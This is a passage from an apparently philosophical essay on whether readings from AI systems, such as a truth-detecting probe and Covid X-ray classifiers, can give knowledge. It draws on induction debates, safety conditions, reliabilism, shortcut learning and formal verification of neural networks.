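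Armstrong claimed that a defender of the simple regularity account cannot take the first step, which is to use a law to explain why the observed Fs are Gs. For her, the "law" that all Fs are Gs just means that the observed Fs are Gs and the unobserved ones are too. The claim about observed Fs repeats what she wanted to explain, and the claim about unobserved Fs has no bearing on it.

Beebee grants Armstrong's assumption that inference to the best explanation is rational. She objects that the evidence consists only of past cases, and that the hypothesis that F and G have been necessarily connected *so far* explains those cases as well as the hypothesis that they are necessarily connected at all times. Only theatemporal hypothesis entails anything about the next F, and inferring it from the other would require the kind of inference Armstrong was trying to justify.

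Defenders of Armstrong might reply that a necessary connection can't stop holding. But Armstrong himself thinks it is contingent whether N relates F and G at all. Beebee imagines a God who glues the two properties together for several billion years and then removes the glue. A more tempting reply is that timeless laws are simpler, because a law that expires needs an expiry date. Foster found laws that expire inherently puzzling. Beebee answers that "so far" neither names a date nor claims that there is one. Similarly, a striker's injury can explain why Liverpool have not been scoring, and the explanation is no worse for leaving open when he will be back.

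Psillos reports that Eduardo Castro makes a further reply: a timeless connection provides a single explanation, where we would otherwise need a separate time-limited one for every moment. Psillos thinks this misunderstands the rival hypothesis, which is that there is a single connection that may have a "best before" date. *Necessarily the old riddle* (2022) uses the time-limited hypothesis against Ellis as well as Armstrong.

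Physicists ignore the far-fetched possibility that gravity will someday stop working as it has. A similar failure is much less far-fetched for a truth detector, because the facts its model learned began to go out of date once training ended. A researcher who finds that high scores have accompanied true answers so far therefore has a specific reason to doubt that they always will.

Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, accepts for the sake of argument that Beebee is right about the sceptic but thinks that explanation still matters to induction. If researchers found that everyone in a sample who had a certain gene also had anaemia, but believed this was a fluke, they should not expect the same pattern outside the sample. For about a decade, Americans' cheese consumption closely matched the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets, and nobody should use one to predict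 the other. Bhogal admits exceptions, such as a trustworthy oracle who reports that a fluke will continue, but the general rule is sensible for detectors. A researcher who can't think of any reason why her probe's scores should follow the truth shouldn't trust them on new answers, however good the test results. A common cause or an ordinary causal history would count as a reason, so it need not be a timeless necessity.

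Beebee's argument does not refute Dretske's account of information. Dretske describes information as something that exists in the world whether or not anyone recognises it, and he defines perceptual knowledge as belief produced by information. If a law tied the display to the truth, the person at the screen could know that Austin is the capital without being able to prove that the law existed. But neither she nor anyone auditing the detector could tell from its past readings alone whether she had this knowledge, because those readings would make the law only probable.

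### What varied evidence can separate

Hume's examples of induction mostly involve repetition. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that scientists and language models both rely on a better kind, which he calls variational induction. Its basic method is to change one circumstance, keep the others fixed, and see whether the result changes. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room can learn which switch controls which light by flipping one switch at a time. She would learn much less by flipping two switches together, even if she did it a thousand times.

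Pietsch argues that in a language model, the earlier tokens play the part of the switches and the next token is the light. One of his examples has four training sentences. The first says that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". Each of the others changes one word of the first. Replacing "word" with "token" leaves the answer as "Hund", replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze". A model that ignores the difference between "German" and "French", or treats "word" and "token" as importantly different, gets at least one of these sentences wrong and incurs a larger loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and Pietsch concludes that, given enough variation, training separates necessary relationships from spurious ones.

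He uses "necessary" in a weaker sense than Armstrong did. A circumstance matters if changing it while the background stays fixed changes the outcome, whether for causal or definitional reasons. Defenders of the regularity account could accept this without believing in Armstrong's N.

One of Pietsch's conditions on the method is homogeneity, which means that everything else that might be relevant must stay fixed. If the only two sentences were "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", three things would have changed at once, and the data would not show which one mattered. Variation can eliminate a rival hypothesis only if the hypothesis conflicts with some of the data. It therefore does not help against Beebee's argument, because past cases, however varied, fit both the hypothesis that a regularity always holds and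 the hypothesis that it has held only so far.

A further result of his limits what a model can learn about the world from text. Suppose that a certain token follows in a share y of the N relevant training passages, and the model gives it probability x. The total cross-entropy loss is

L = −N [y ln x + (1 − y) ln(1 − x)],

and it is lowest when x = y. In other words, training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. If 70 per cent of the passages that named Australia's capital wrongly said "Sydney", a model that had learned only from those passages, and had learned them perfectly, would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7. Pietsch includes factual content among the things that models can pick up in this way, and they plainly do pick up a lot of it. But the relationships that training tests directly hold between words and other words. They extend to the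 facts only as far as the people who wrote the words got the facts right.

### What could tie an activation to a fact

A law connecting the detector with the truth would have to relate having activations that the probe scores at 0.97 to being a true answer. Neither looks like a property that could appear in a law of nature. The first depends on the coefficients of one probe and the weights of one model. Those weights typically started as small random numbers, so a second training run could put the pattern somewhere else. The second is not a single physical condition. "Austin is the capital of Texas" is true because of decisions that people made about their government, and "gold is denser than lead" is true because of how atoms are built. The only apparent way for both facts to produce the same signal is through people having written them down.

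Pietsch's own method can locate the connection. Alongside the method of difference, he describes a counterpart for finding irrelevant circumstances. A circumstance is irrelevant if changing it makes no difference to the result, with everything else suitably fixed. Moving the capital of Texas today would not change the detector's reading, so the capital's present location is irrelevant to it. If Texas had moved its capital to Houston fifty years ago, books and web pages would have been different, training would have produced different weights, and the model would probably have answered "Houston". The reading therefore depends on the world as people had described it before training ended. Unlike a thermometer, which keeps responding to its room, the detector does not respond to later changes.

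So training supplies a history. Most writers got the capital right, the model learned from what they wrote, annotators labelled its answers, and researchers fitted a probe to the labels. This history is a perfectly good reason for scores and truth to go together, and it would satisfy Shea or Bhogal. But exceptions can enter at every one of these steps, including the labelling, where Obeso and colleagues found mistakes. (The arithmetic that leads from the prompt to the score has no exceptions of this kind, but it connects numbers inside the computer with one another.)

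Dretske distinguished carrying a certain kind of information from having the role of carrying it. He held that a brain structure can acquire this role through learning, and that later instances of the structure sometimes fail to perform it. He counted those failures as false beliefs. By analogy, training could give a pattern of activations the role of marking true answers without guaranteeing that it performs the role on any given occasion.

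Someone could try to reach a probability of 1 by having the signal indicate a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a related difficulty, the disjunction problem. If small dogs sometimes trigger a person's concept of a cat, it is unclear why the concept means "cat" and not "cat or small dog". Similarly, a truth signal that also responded to popular errors might be a perfect sign that an answer is "true or widely repeated", but it would not establish that the answer is true, which is what the user wanted to know.

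Background knowledge can also raise the probability to 1. If she already knows that every answer about a state capital with a score above 0.95 is true, then the probability that "Austin" is true, given the score and her background knowledge k, is 1. The reading meets Dretske's definition, since she could not have been sure without the score. However, the difficulty now lies entirely in k, which includes a generalisation that testing can't establish.

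The same strictness would disqualify almost everything people rely on, including Suppes's counter and any atlas that might contain a misprint. Dretske wrote that the only reason he knew for not setting the probability at 1 was the worry that few signals, or none, would ever reach it. He answered that a signal only has to rule out the relevant alternatives. A driver who reads her fuel gauge doesn't have to rule out that somebody rewired it overnight, unless there is some real prospect of that. If the probability only has to be 1 across the relevant possibilities, the detector might meet the standard for "Austin", since states rarely move their capitals, and fail it for the name of a country's prime minister. Necessity of this kind doesn't exclude every way the answer could have been false, and whether a reading qualifies depends on which possibilities one is entitled to ignore.

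## The view that an output must hold up across nearby possibilities

On the third view, the person at the screen can know that Austin is the capital of Texas even though the display leaves some chance of error, provided that she could not easily have been wrong. This condition is weaker than Dretske's probability of 1, because far-fetched ways of being wrong do not count. But a high probability is not enough to meet it, because an unlikely mistake can still be one that could easily have happened.

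### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers usually state the idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is near the actual one if little would have to change to bring it about.

Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Someone's belief that p is sensitive if, had p been false, she would not have believed p by the same method. To test this, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which p is false, however different from ours they are, and ask whether she still believes p by that method.

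Ernest Sosa defended the safety condition in 1999, and Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard developed their own versions. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. If w is the actual world and d measures the distance between worlds, her belief that p is safe when

for every world w′ with d(w, w′) < ε, if she believes p in w′, then p is true in w′.

Worlds further away than ε make no difference.

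Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, illustrates safety with a stopped clock. Someone sees the clock showing 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14, which by chance is correct. If only one clock in a thousand has stopped, her belief is also very probable given what she knows. But if she had looked a minute later, the clock would still have shown 8:14 and she would have been wrong, so her belief is neither sensitive nor safe, however many other clocks work. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) attributes to Pritchard the general point that an improbable event is close if a small change would bring it about, while a fairly probable one can be remote.

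Her belief that "Austin" is correct is insensitive. If Austin were not the capital, the most likely reason would be a recent move, as in the Houston case, and the display would still read "true". But her belief can still be safe, because worlds where Texas has just moved its capital are remote. A belief based on an atlas printed last year is also insensitive but can be safe, which makes sensitivity look too strict.

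Safety, as defined so far, is too lenient. Austin could hardly have failed to be the capital, so the belief that it is the capital is true in all the nearby worlds and would be safe even if the display showed "true" at random. Defenders of safety often respond by asking whether the same method could easily have produced a different belief that is false. Suppose that a slightly different wording would have made the model write "Houston", and that the display would still have shown "true". Then she could easily have believed that Houston is the capital, so she was lucky to end up with a true belief.

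### Why trust might require knowledge

Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that a good success rate is not enough. To trust a model, on his account, is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, without inquiring further. Many philosophers hold that people should believe only what they know. If they are right, a model is trustworthy only when its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Accuracy alone can come too cheaply for that. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is right 98 per cent of the time. (He also compares some models' outputs with bare statistical evidence, which many philosophers think cannot give knowledge.)

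The conclusion applies only to full reliance. A doctor who treats a diagnosis as one piece of evidence and orders a laboratory test doesn't trust the model in Vandenburgh's sense, and she can use an output that is only probable. But the person at the screen has no atlas, so if she accepts "Austin", she relies completely on the detector.

He concludes that a trustworthy model must respond to the right features of its input and keep working when circumstances change in ways they easily could. His main example is a set of classifiers that appeared to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays.

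### The Covid X-ray classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of classifier that several teams had recently published. They used 408 Covid-positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with disease. They also trained classifiers on a second collection, whose positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

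Each classifier had an AUROC above 0.99 on unseen images from its own collection, but the figures fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other collection. Guessing scores 0.5, so each classifier lost between 47 and 60 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The same gap appeared with simpler models and in a test that counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid. The result of that test makes it unlikely that the gap arose simply because the two collections defined the disease differently.

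The researchers then made saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by its contribution to the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

To check what the maps suggested, the team edited the images. They swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray, and the model's odds that the negative patient had Covid rose from about one in a million to about even. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the odds rose several hundredfold.

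DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, that clinicians probably used such models rarely or never, since most diagnoses relied on laboratory tests. So the case is evidence about how a test score can mislead, not about harm to patients.

### What inspection added to the test score

A fall in AUROC at a new hospital shows that a classifier has a problem but doesn't identify the cause. The maps and edits identified particular cues. They also showed that some shortcuts still work at new hospitals, so testing there can miss them. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and DeGrave and colleagues found that this ability carries over well between collections. If Covid were more common among men in both collections, a classifier could use the patient's sex to help predict Covid and pass the tests on both. The team concluded that only a minority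 of their models' performance came from genuine signs of Covid.

Vandenburgh uses the inspection to find nearby worlds. Once we know that a classifier responds to a marker, we can describe a patient with healthy lungs whose X-ray has that marker. Such a patient could easily have been scanned instead. If the classifier would have diagnosed her with Covid, its correct diagnosis of the actual patient was unsafe.

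*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly to people whose beliefs are true by luck. The comparison seems hasty, because a model could reach an answer by a sound process and describe that process badly. Evidence about the model's internal process would help distinguish a lucky answer from a sound one that the model explained badly.

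### Justification without looking inside

Computational reliabilism holds that people can be justified in believing an output without this kind of evidence. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced the view in 2018 for computer simulations. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan list the view's four safeguards: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

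In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time, not just a good record so far. People find out whether an algorithm has this propensity from "reliability indicators", which include its technical performance, its fit with established science and the scrutiny of other researchers. He compares this with a microscope, which scientists trust because of the laws of optics used to build it, the observer's prior knowledge and a community able to accept or reject what the observer reports.

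Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort over 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Durán misreads its AUROC of 0.954 as meaning that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that showing how the network used facial features could not justify calling anyone a criminal, because this would defend the output by citing the same functions that produced it. The network is not credible because it has no connection with what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions.

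The circularity objection applies to treating a model's use of certain features as proof that they are the right ones, but not to inspecting a model for faults, which is what DeGrave and colleagues did. Durán accepts in a footnote that a defender of explanation methods could use them to argue that the network ignored scientifically relevant aspects of the photographs.

A reliabilist could also have rejected the Covid classifiers without inspecting their internals. According to the Allen School, the team was suspicious from the start because the positive and negative images came from different places. That fact about the data counts as a reliability indicator. Supporters of either view can therefore reject these classifiers and treat inspection as useful evidence.

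The two views still differ on shortcuts that work. Vandenburgh describes a classifier that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the background. Since gulls are usually near water, it could be right nearly all the time, and a reliabilist could accept its outputs. Vandenburgh would not, because the classifier would have labeled a warbler in front of the same water as a gull. The reliabilist's answer seems good enough for someone counting birds over a season. Whether it is good enough for someone who needs to know if a particular bird is a gull depends on how easily a warbler could have been there instead.

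Grote and colleagues raise a different problem for computational reliabilism. Past success and expert approval are good safeguards only in a field with settled standards, which machine learning often disrupts. For example, people still dispute how far judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk.

### Over which cases a model must be reliable

Both of these views also need a range of cases. Reliability over a set of cases C is

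r(C) = (true outputs in C) / (all outputs in C),

so the same model can have a different reliability for every choice of C.

A test estimates r for one choice. Suppose that researchers draw N test cases at random from a fixed distribution and have not used them to build the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the test score differs from the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). With 1,000 cases and a δ of 5 percentage points, that bound is about 1.3 per cent. As Grote and colleagues stress, guarantees of this kind cover only cases from the same distribution. An AUROC from a test has the same limit. The Covid classifiers' figures above 0.99 could be good estimates of how well the classifiers rank images from similar mixtures, yet provide little information about how they would perform at a hospital elsewhere.

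Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that C cannot be every possible input. Most possible images are meaningless static, and an image classifier will usually label them anyway. It can also mislabel realistic images. In one study he cites, a classifier got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong when pictures of vehicles were rotated, taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. If C included all of these images, almost no AI system would be reliable, and nobody could gain a justified belief from one.

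The range C can also be too small. Someone who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them gets the right answer for 2 × 2, so their method is 100 per cent reliable if we measure it on that problem alone. If we chose C by looking at where a method succeeds, every true output would count as reliable.

Buijsman therefore limits the range to inputs that are similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes, and to outputs with similar content. It should include cases where the system gives that kind of answer and cases where it should have, since otherwise we would miss the ones it failed to detect. He also requires that the reliability not be accidental. In one of his examples, software that classified people's gender from photographs was about 99 per cent accurate for white men but only 65.3 per cent accurate for the group on which it did worst. Under his rule, the software's reliability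 depends on the face it is classifying.

For "Austin", we would measure the detector on similar questions about capitals under this rule, and ignore its performance on poetry or chemistry. But the rule does not specify whether those questions should include Australian states, or only American states whose capital is not their largest city. A detector could have a different error rate on each set.

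### Who decides which possibilities are near

Vandenburgh gives two reasons why the numerical distance between a neural network's input images does not measure how close two possibilities are. First, if a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel might have been different, but the world would have been nearly the same. Second, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the distance between the images would be zero, although a great deal would have to change for that to happen.

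He suggests instead that a possibility is near if its probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold. For example, a classifier might reliably tell Covid patients from healthy ones but mistake SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, they are all unsafe, even the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS.

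Whether a diagnosis counts as safe depends on how we divide up the possibilities, so the proposal needs a principled way to divide them. Suppose that 2 per cent of the patients diagnosed with Covid really have SARS, and that a possibility counts as near if its probability is at least 1 per cent. "The patient has SARS" is then a near possibility, so the diagnosis is unsafe. If we instead list the SARS patients on four wards as separate possibilities, at 0.5 per cent each, none reaches the threshold and the same diagnosis is safe. We could also put every kind of mistake into a single possibility, "the diagnosis is wrong". Safety would then amount to having a high enough probability, which is the view the proposal was meant to improve on.

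Engineers face a practical version of this choice. Grote and colleagues describe an account on which a model is robust if its performance stays fairly stable under the changes people can reasonably expect in its setting. How much loss of performance is acceptable, on this account, depends on how serious mistakes would be. So the people who deploy a model have to judge, well or badly, what changes to expect and how much mistakes would matter, and they can't learn either by inspecting the network.

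An attacker can change some classifiers' outputs by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh does not think this alone prevents people from gaining knowledge from such a classifier, since a person could also be fooled by a mule painted to look like a zebra. The vulnerability matters only if an attack is likely enough where the model is used, so keeping attackers away from the inputs could make an unsafe output safe without any change to the model's weights. Internal evidence alone therefore cannot show that an output is safe, because safety also depends on what the model is likely to encounter.

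### Whether inspection can establish safety

If everyone agrees on which possibilities are near, inspection is much better at showing that an output is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. One nearby case in which the same method goes wrong refutes safety, but even a hundred successes don't show that the method would succeed in the untested cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* illustrates this limit with classifiers trained to look for particular shortcuts in collections of Covid X-rays. The classifiers found cues from image sharpness and contrast in one widely available collection, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. That is evidence against those two shortcuts in the curated collections, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought to look for.

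Inspection methods can also fail. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that several explanation methods can agree with one another and all be wrong, and that researchers usually have no independent record of why a network produced its output to check them against. They ask first for evidence that each method gives consistent results across relevantly similar cases, and then for agreement between methods. DeGrave and colleagues could also check their explanation by editing the marker and watching the prediction change.

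Inspection can also raise false alarms. Vandenburgh imagines a simple model that takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should output the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1, z is 1.3, and an explanation method could reasonably attribute part of that to y. This looks like a shortcut, since y should be irrelevant. But if y had been 0, z would have been 1 and the output would have been the same. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. The model is therefore always right, and the contribution from y does no harm. Vandenburgh concludes that interpretation may offer only defeasible evidence that something is going wrong.

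In the same example, inspection could do more than add evidence, because the model has only four possible inputs. Anyone who knows the formula can check all four and establish that the model never makes a mistake. For "Austin", nobody can list every nearby wording of the question, and the correct answer depends on the government of Texas, which is not one of the model's inputs.

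## The view that a known mechanism can yield a proof

Like the model with four possible inputs, every neural network is a mathematical function once training ends and its weights are fixed. It turns numbers into other numbers by adding, multiplying and a few other simple operations. (A chatbot may pick its words at random, but the function determines the probabilities.) Anyone who has the weights can therefore deduce some claims about the outputs, and in Hume's terms these claims are relations of ideas.

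On the fourth view, deductions of this kind can verify something about a network in the strictest sense, but it is hard to deduce anything worth knowing. Running the network on one prompt proves only what it outputs for that prompt. A useful claim covers many inputs, usually far more than anyone could run, so a proof has to deal with them in groups.

### Proofs about a region of inputs

Neural-network verification is the branch of computer science that seeks such proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem as a search for a counterexample. Given a network f, a region X of inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs, the task is to determine whether f(x) is unsafe for any x in X. If there is no such x, then "for every x in X, f(x) is safe" is a theorem about the network.

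A tiny network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. It computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z), a very common operation in neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is sound, meaning that the true value can never lie outside it, but it is too loose to prove the claim. The next step is to split the region. If x is positive or zero, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. So y is at most 1 everywhere in the region, which proves the claim.

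Splitting takes a lot of computation because each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analyzed 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any nearby intruder, and either advise the aircraft to turn or indicate that it is clear of conflict and can continue.

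Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, treats the whole network as a set of equations and looks for a counterexample that satisfies them. It lets a candidate temporarily break the ReLU rule at some nodes, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when repairs are not enough. In their experiments, the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the network's advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close enough and on a collision course.

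A proof like this has no error rate within the region it covers, unlike the imaginary detector, which passes 5 per cent of false answers. It can also address whether the advice is right, because the facts that determine this, the intruder's position and heading, are among the network's inputs.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose problems included ACAS Xu and several image classifiers. Usually nobody knows the right answer to a problem beforehand, so the rules discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

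Many of these problems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change how the network classifies it. A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the classification is correct. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the image.

### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

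Reluplex needed the weights of the ACAS Xu networks, but nobody had to understand how the networks worked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove more about it with less work. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to output the largest number in a list of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The team trained 151 models, each from a different random seed (the number that sets a model's initial weights). On average, the models answered 99.92 per cent of all lists correctly.

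The theorems state that a model's accuracy over all possible lists is at least b. Each proof has two parts. One is a verifier program C, which takes the weights of any model with this architecture and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

for every model M, C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular model then gives b, and the record of the run completes the proof. The argument is short compared with this record, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

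There are two extreme ways to write C. A program that always outputs 0 is never wrong, since no accuracy is below 0, but it is useless. A brute-force program runs the model on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers. Its bound equals the true accuracy, but computing it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

To find something in between, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. Each model has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the numbers in the list. They found that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest one usually dominates the average. The head then copies the dominant number to the output. The order of the list hardly matters, and neither does a "direct path" that bypasses the head.

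Their "cubic" proof uses part of this understanding. The researchers proved that a model of this kind must get a list such as 7, 23, 58, 12 right if it gets a certain set of simpler lists right. The simpler lists have the same largest number (58) and the same last number (12), and fill the remaining places with at most one other value from the list, as in 7, 7, 58, 12. The verifier therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, and it can save more work by assuming the worst about their order. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

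The remaining proofs, which Gross and colleagues call "sub-cubic", avoid going through every combination of three numbers. There were 100 of these, which with brute force and the cubic proof makes 102 strategies, and the team ran them on all 151 models. Here are four of them with their average results:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
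| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a shorter proof leaves out more detail about the model and must assume the worst case for everything it leaves out.

The "mean+diff" trick in the last row shows how understanding can reduce this loss. Suppose a model's margin of success is f + g, where f and g both depend on a number y. When y is 0, f is 0 and g is 10. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is 0. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of f and the worst case of g separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0, because it pairs values that never occur together. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on y can move the part that varies with y into f before looking for the worst case, which gives the correct margin of 10. Gross and colleagues had studied the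 models and knew which parts varied with which quantities. Using this knowledge doubled the average guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

Their interpretation could have been wrong in places without making any of the theorems false, because the argument for C covers every possible set of weights, including weights that implement a quite different method. If the researchers had misunderstood a model, C would have produced a low but still correct bound for it. They found some evidence of this effect in several proofs that treat the attention weights as depending only on a number's size. The closer this was to the truth for a given model, the tighter its bound tended to be.

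*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) judges compact proofs a promising method because they take account of many of the qualities that philosophers look for in a good explanation. It also holds that explanatory theories can be falsified but never proven true. The two claims are compatible because Gross and colleagues proved that the models are accurate. They used the explanation "It attends to the largest number and copies it" to help find the proofs, but they did not prove the explanation itself.

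### Why small errors add up

The approach has a serious problem with noise, meaning small irregularities in the weights that play no recognisable part in the mechanism. The attention pattern in these models comes from multiplying several matrices (grids of weights), and replacing the product with a much simpler matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

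If 10,000 independent errors of size 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel, and noise provides no basis for showing that. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

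The team extended the method to longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent. But the models were of the same simple kind, with only one layer and none of the feed-forward blocks that language models have between their attention layers. The team announced a follow-up on networks that have such a block and do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and left open whether the approach would work for larger models.

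### Guarantees about circuits

The circuits that researchers usually report have no guarantee at all. They test a circuit by patching constant values into the rest of the network and comparing the output with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues used verifiers to replace the sample with a continuous region. A circuit C is input-robust if, for every input z in the region,

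‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_C(z) is the output of the patched network and δ is the largest difference that the researcher will accept. To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. "The two outputs never differ by more than δ" is then an ordinary property that an existing verifier can try to prove.

Their second guarantee is that a circuit is patching-robust, meaning that it stays within δ of the network for *all* the values that the other components could take on inputs from the region. This addresses the objection that a circuit may seem to work only because the researcher happened to patch in convenient constants.

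The third guarantee concerns size, since a circuit that includes most of the network explains little. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network of six components whose combined output always equals its second input, x₂. The first component computes x₂ by itself, and the second and third cancel each other out. A circuit made of these three looks minimal because removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves a circuit that works. A stricter definition requires that no combination of parts be removable, but it still allows a two-component circuit made of the second and fourth, which together compute x₂ in a different way. The strictest definition requires the smallest working circuit, which is the first component alone.

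They tested their algorithms on image networks standard in verification research. Circuits found by the usual sampling method could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input, while circuits found by the new algorithms came with proofs that they would keep matching it within the chosen region. In the toy network, however, two different circuits reproduce the same function exactly, so proving that a circuit agrees with the network doesn't prove that it is the only one that does.

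In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) applied concepts from formal methods to a two-layer transformer that takes language-like input. They trained it on 2-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A simple example is "(A or B) and (B or not C)". The formulas in the study had ten bracketed clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76 per cent of those in the test set.

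The researchers concluded that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments. Each neuron responds to some combination of these assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of the neurons is strongly active. A person might solve the problem in a similar way by writing out a truth table.

Palumbo and colleagues then set out four axioms that an interpretation must satisfy. Roughly, each step of the interpretation should match the corresponding step in the network, whether its input comes from the network's previous step or from the interpretation's earlier steps. Replacing the network's steps with interpreted ones, either one at a time or all together up to a given point, should also leave the final answer unchanged. Each axiom allows a rate of exceptions, ε.

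The team estimated ε by testing, although the word "axiom" suggests a proof. For the parsing step, the interpretation matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas. With 95 per cent confidence, that puts the rate of exceptions below about 1 in 27,000, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Other steps had more exceptions. A simple description of the 34 neurons failed to match their activity on up to 31 per cent of formulas, and a more complicated one on up to 18 per cent. Yet the simple description predicted the final answer better, with exceptions on at most 0.3 per cent of formulas, compared with 1.3 per cent for the complicated one. Someone who looked only at the outputs would therefore have preferred the description that matched the neurons less well.

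This case shows which half of the work deduction can do. Whether testing every assignment solves 2-SAT is a question of logic, and the researchers could check their neuron descriptions with an automated solver. Whether this particular network does so is something they learned from samples. (Statistical certificates for circuits have the same character.)

### Deducing an average without a proof

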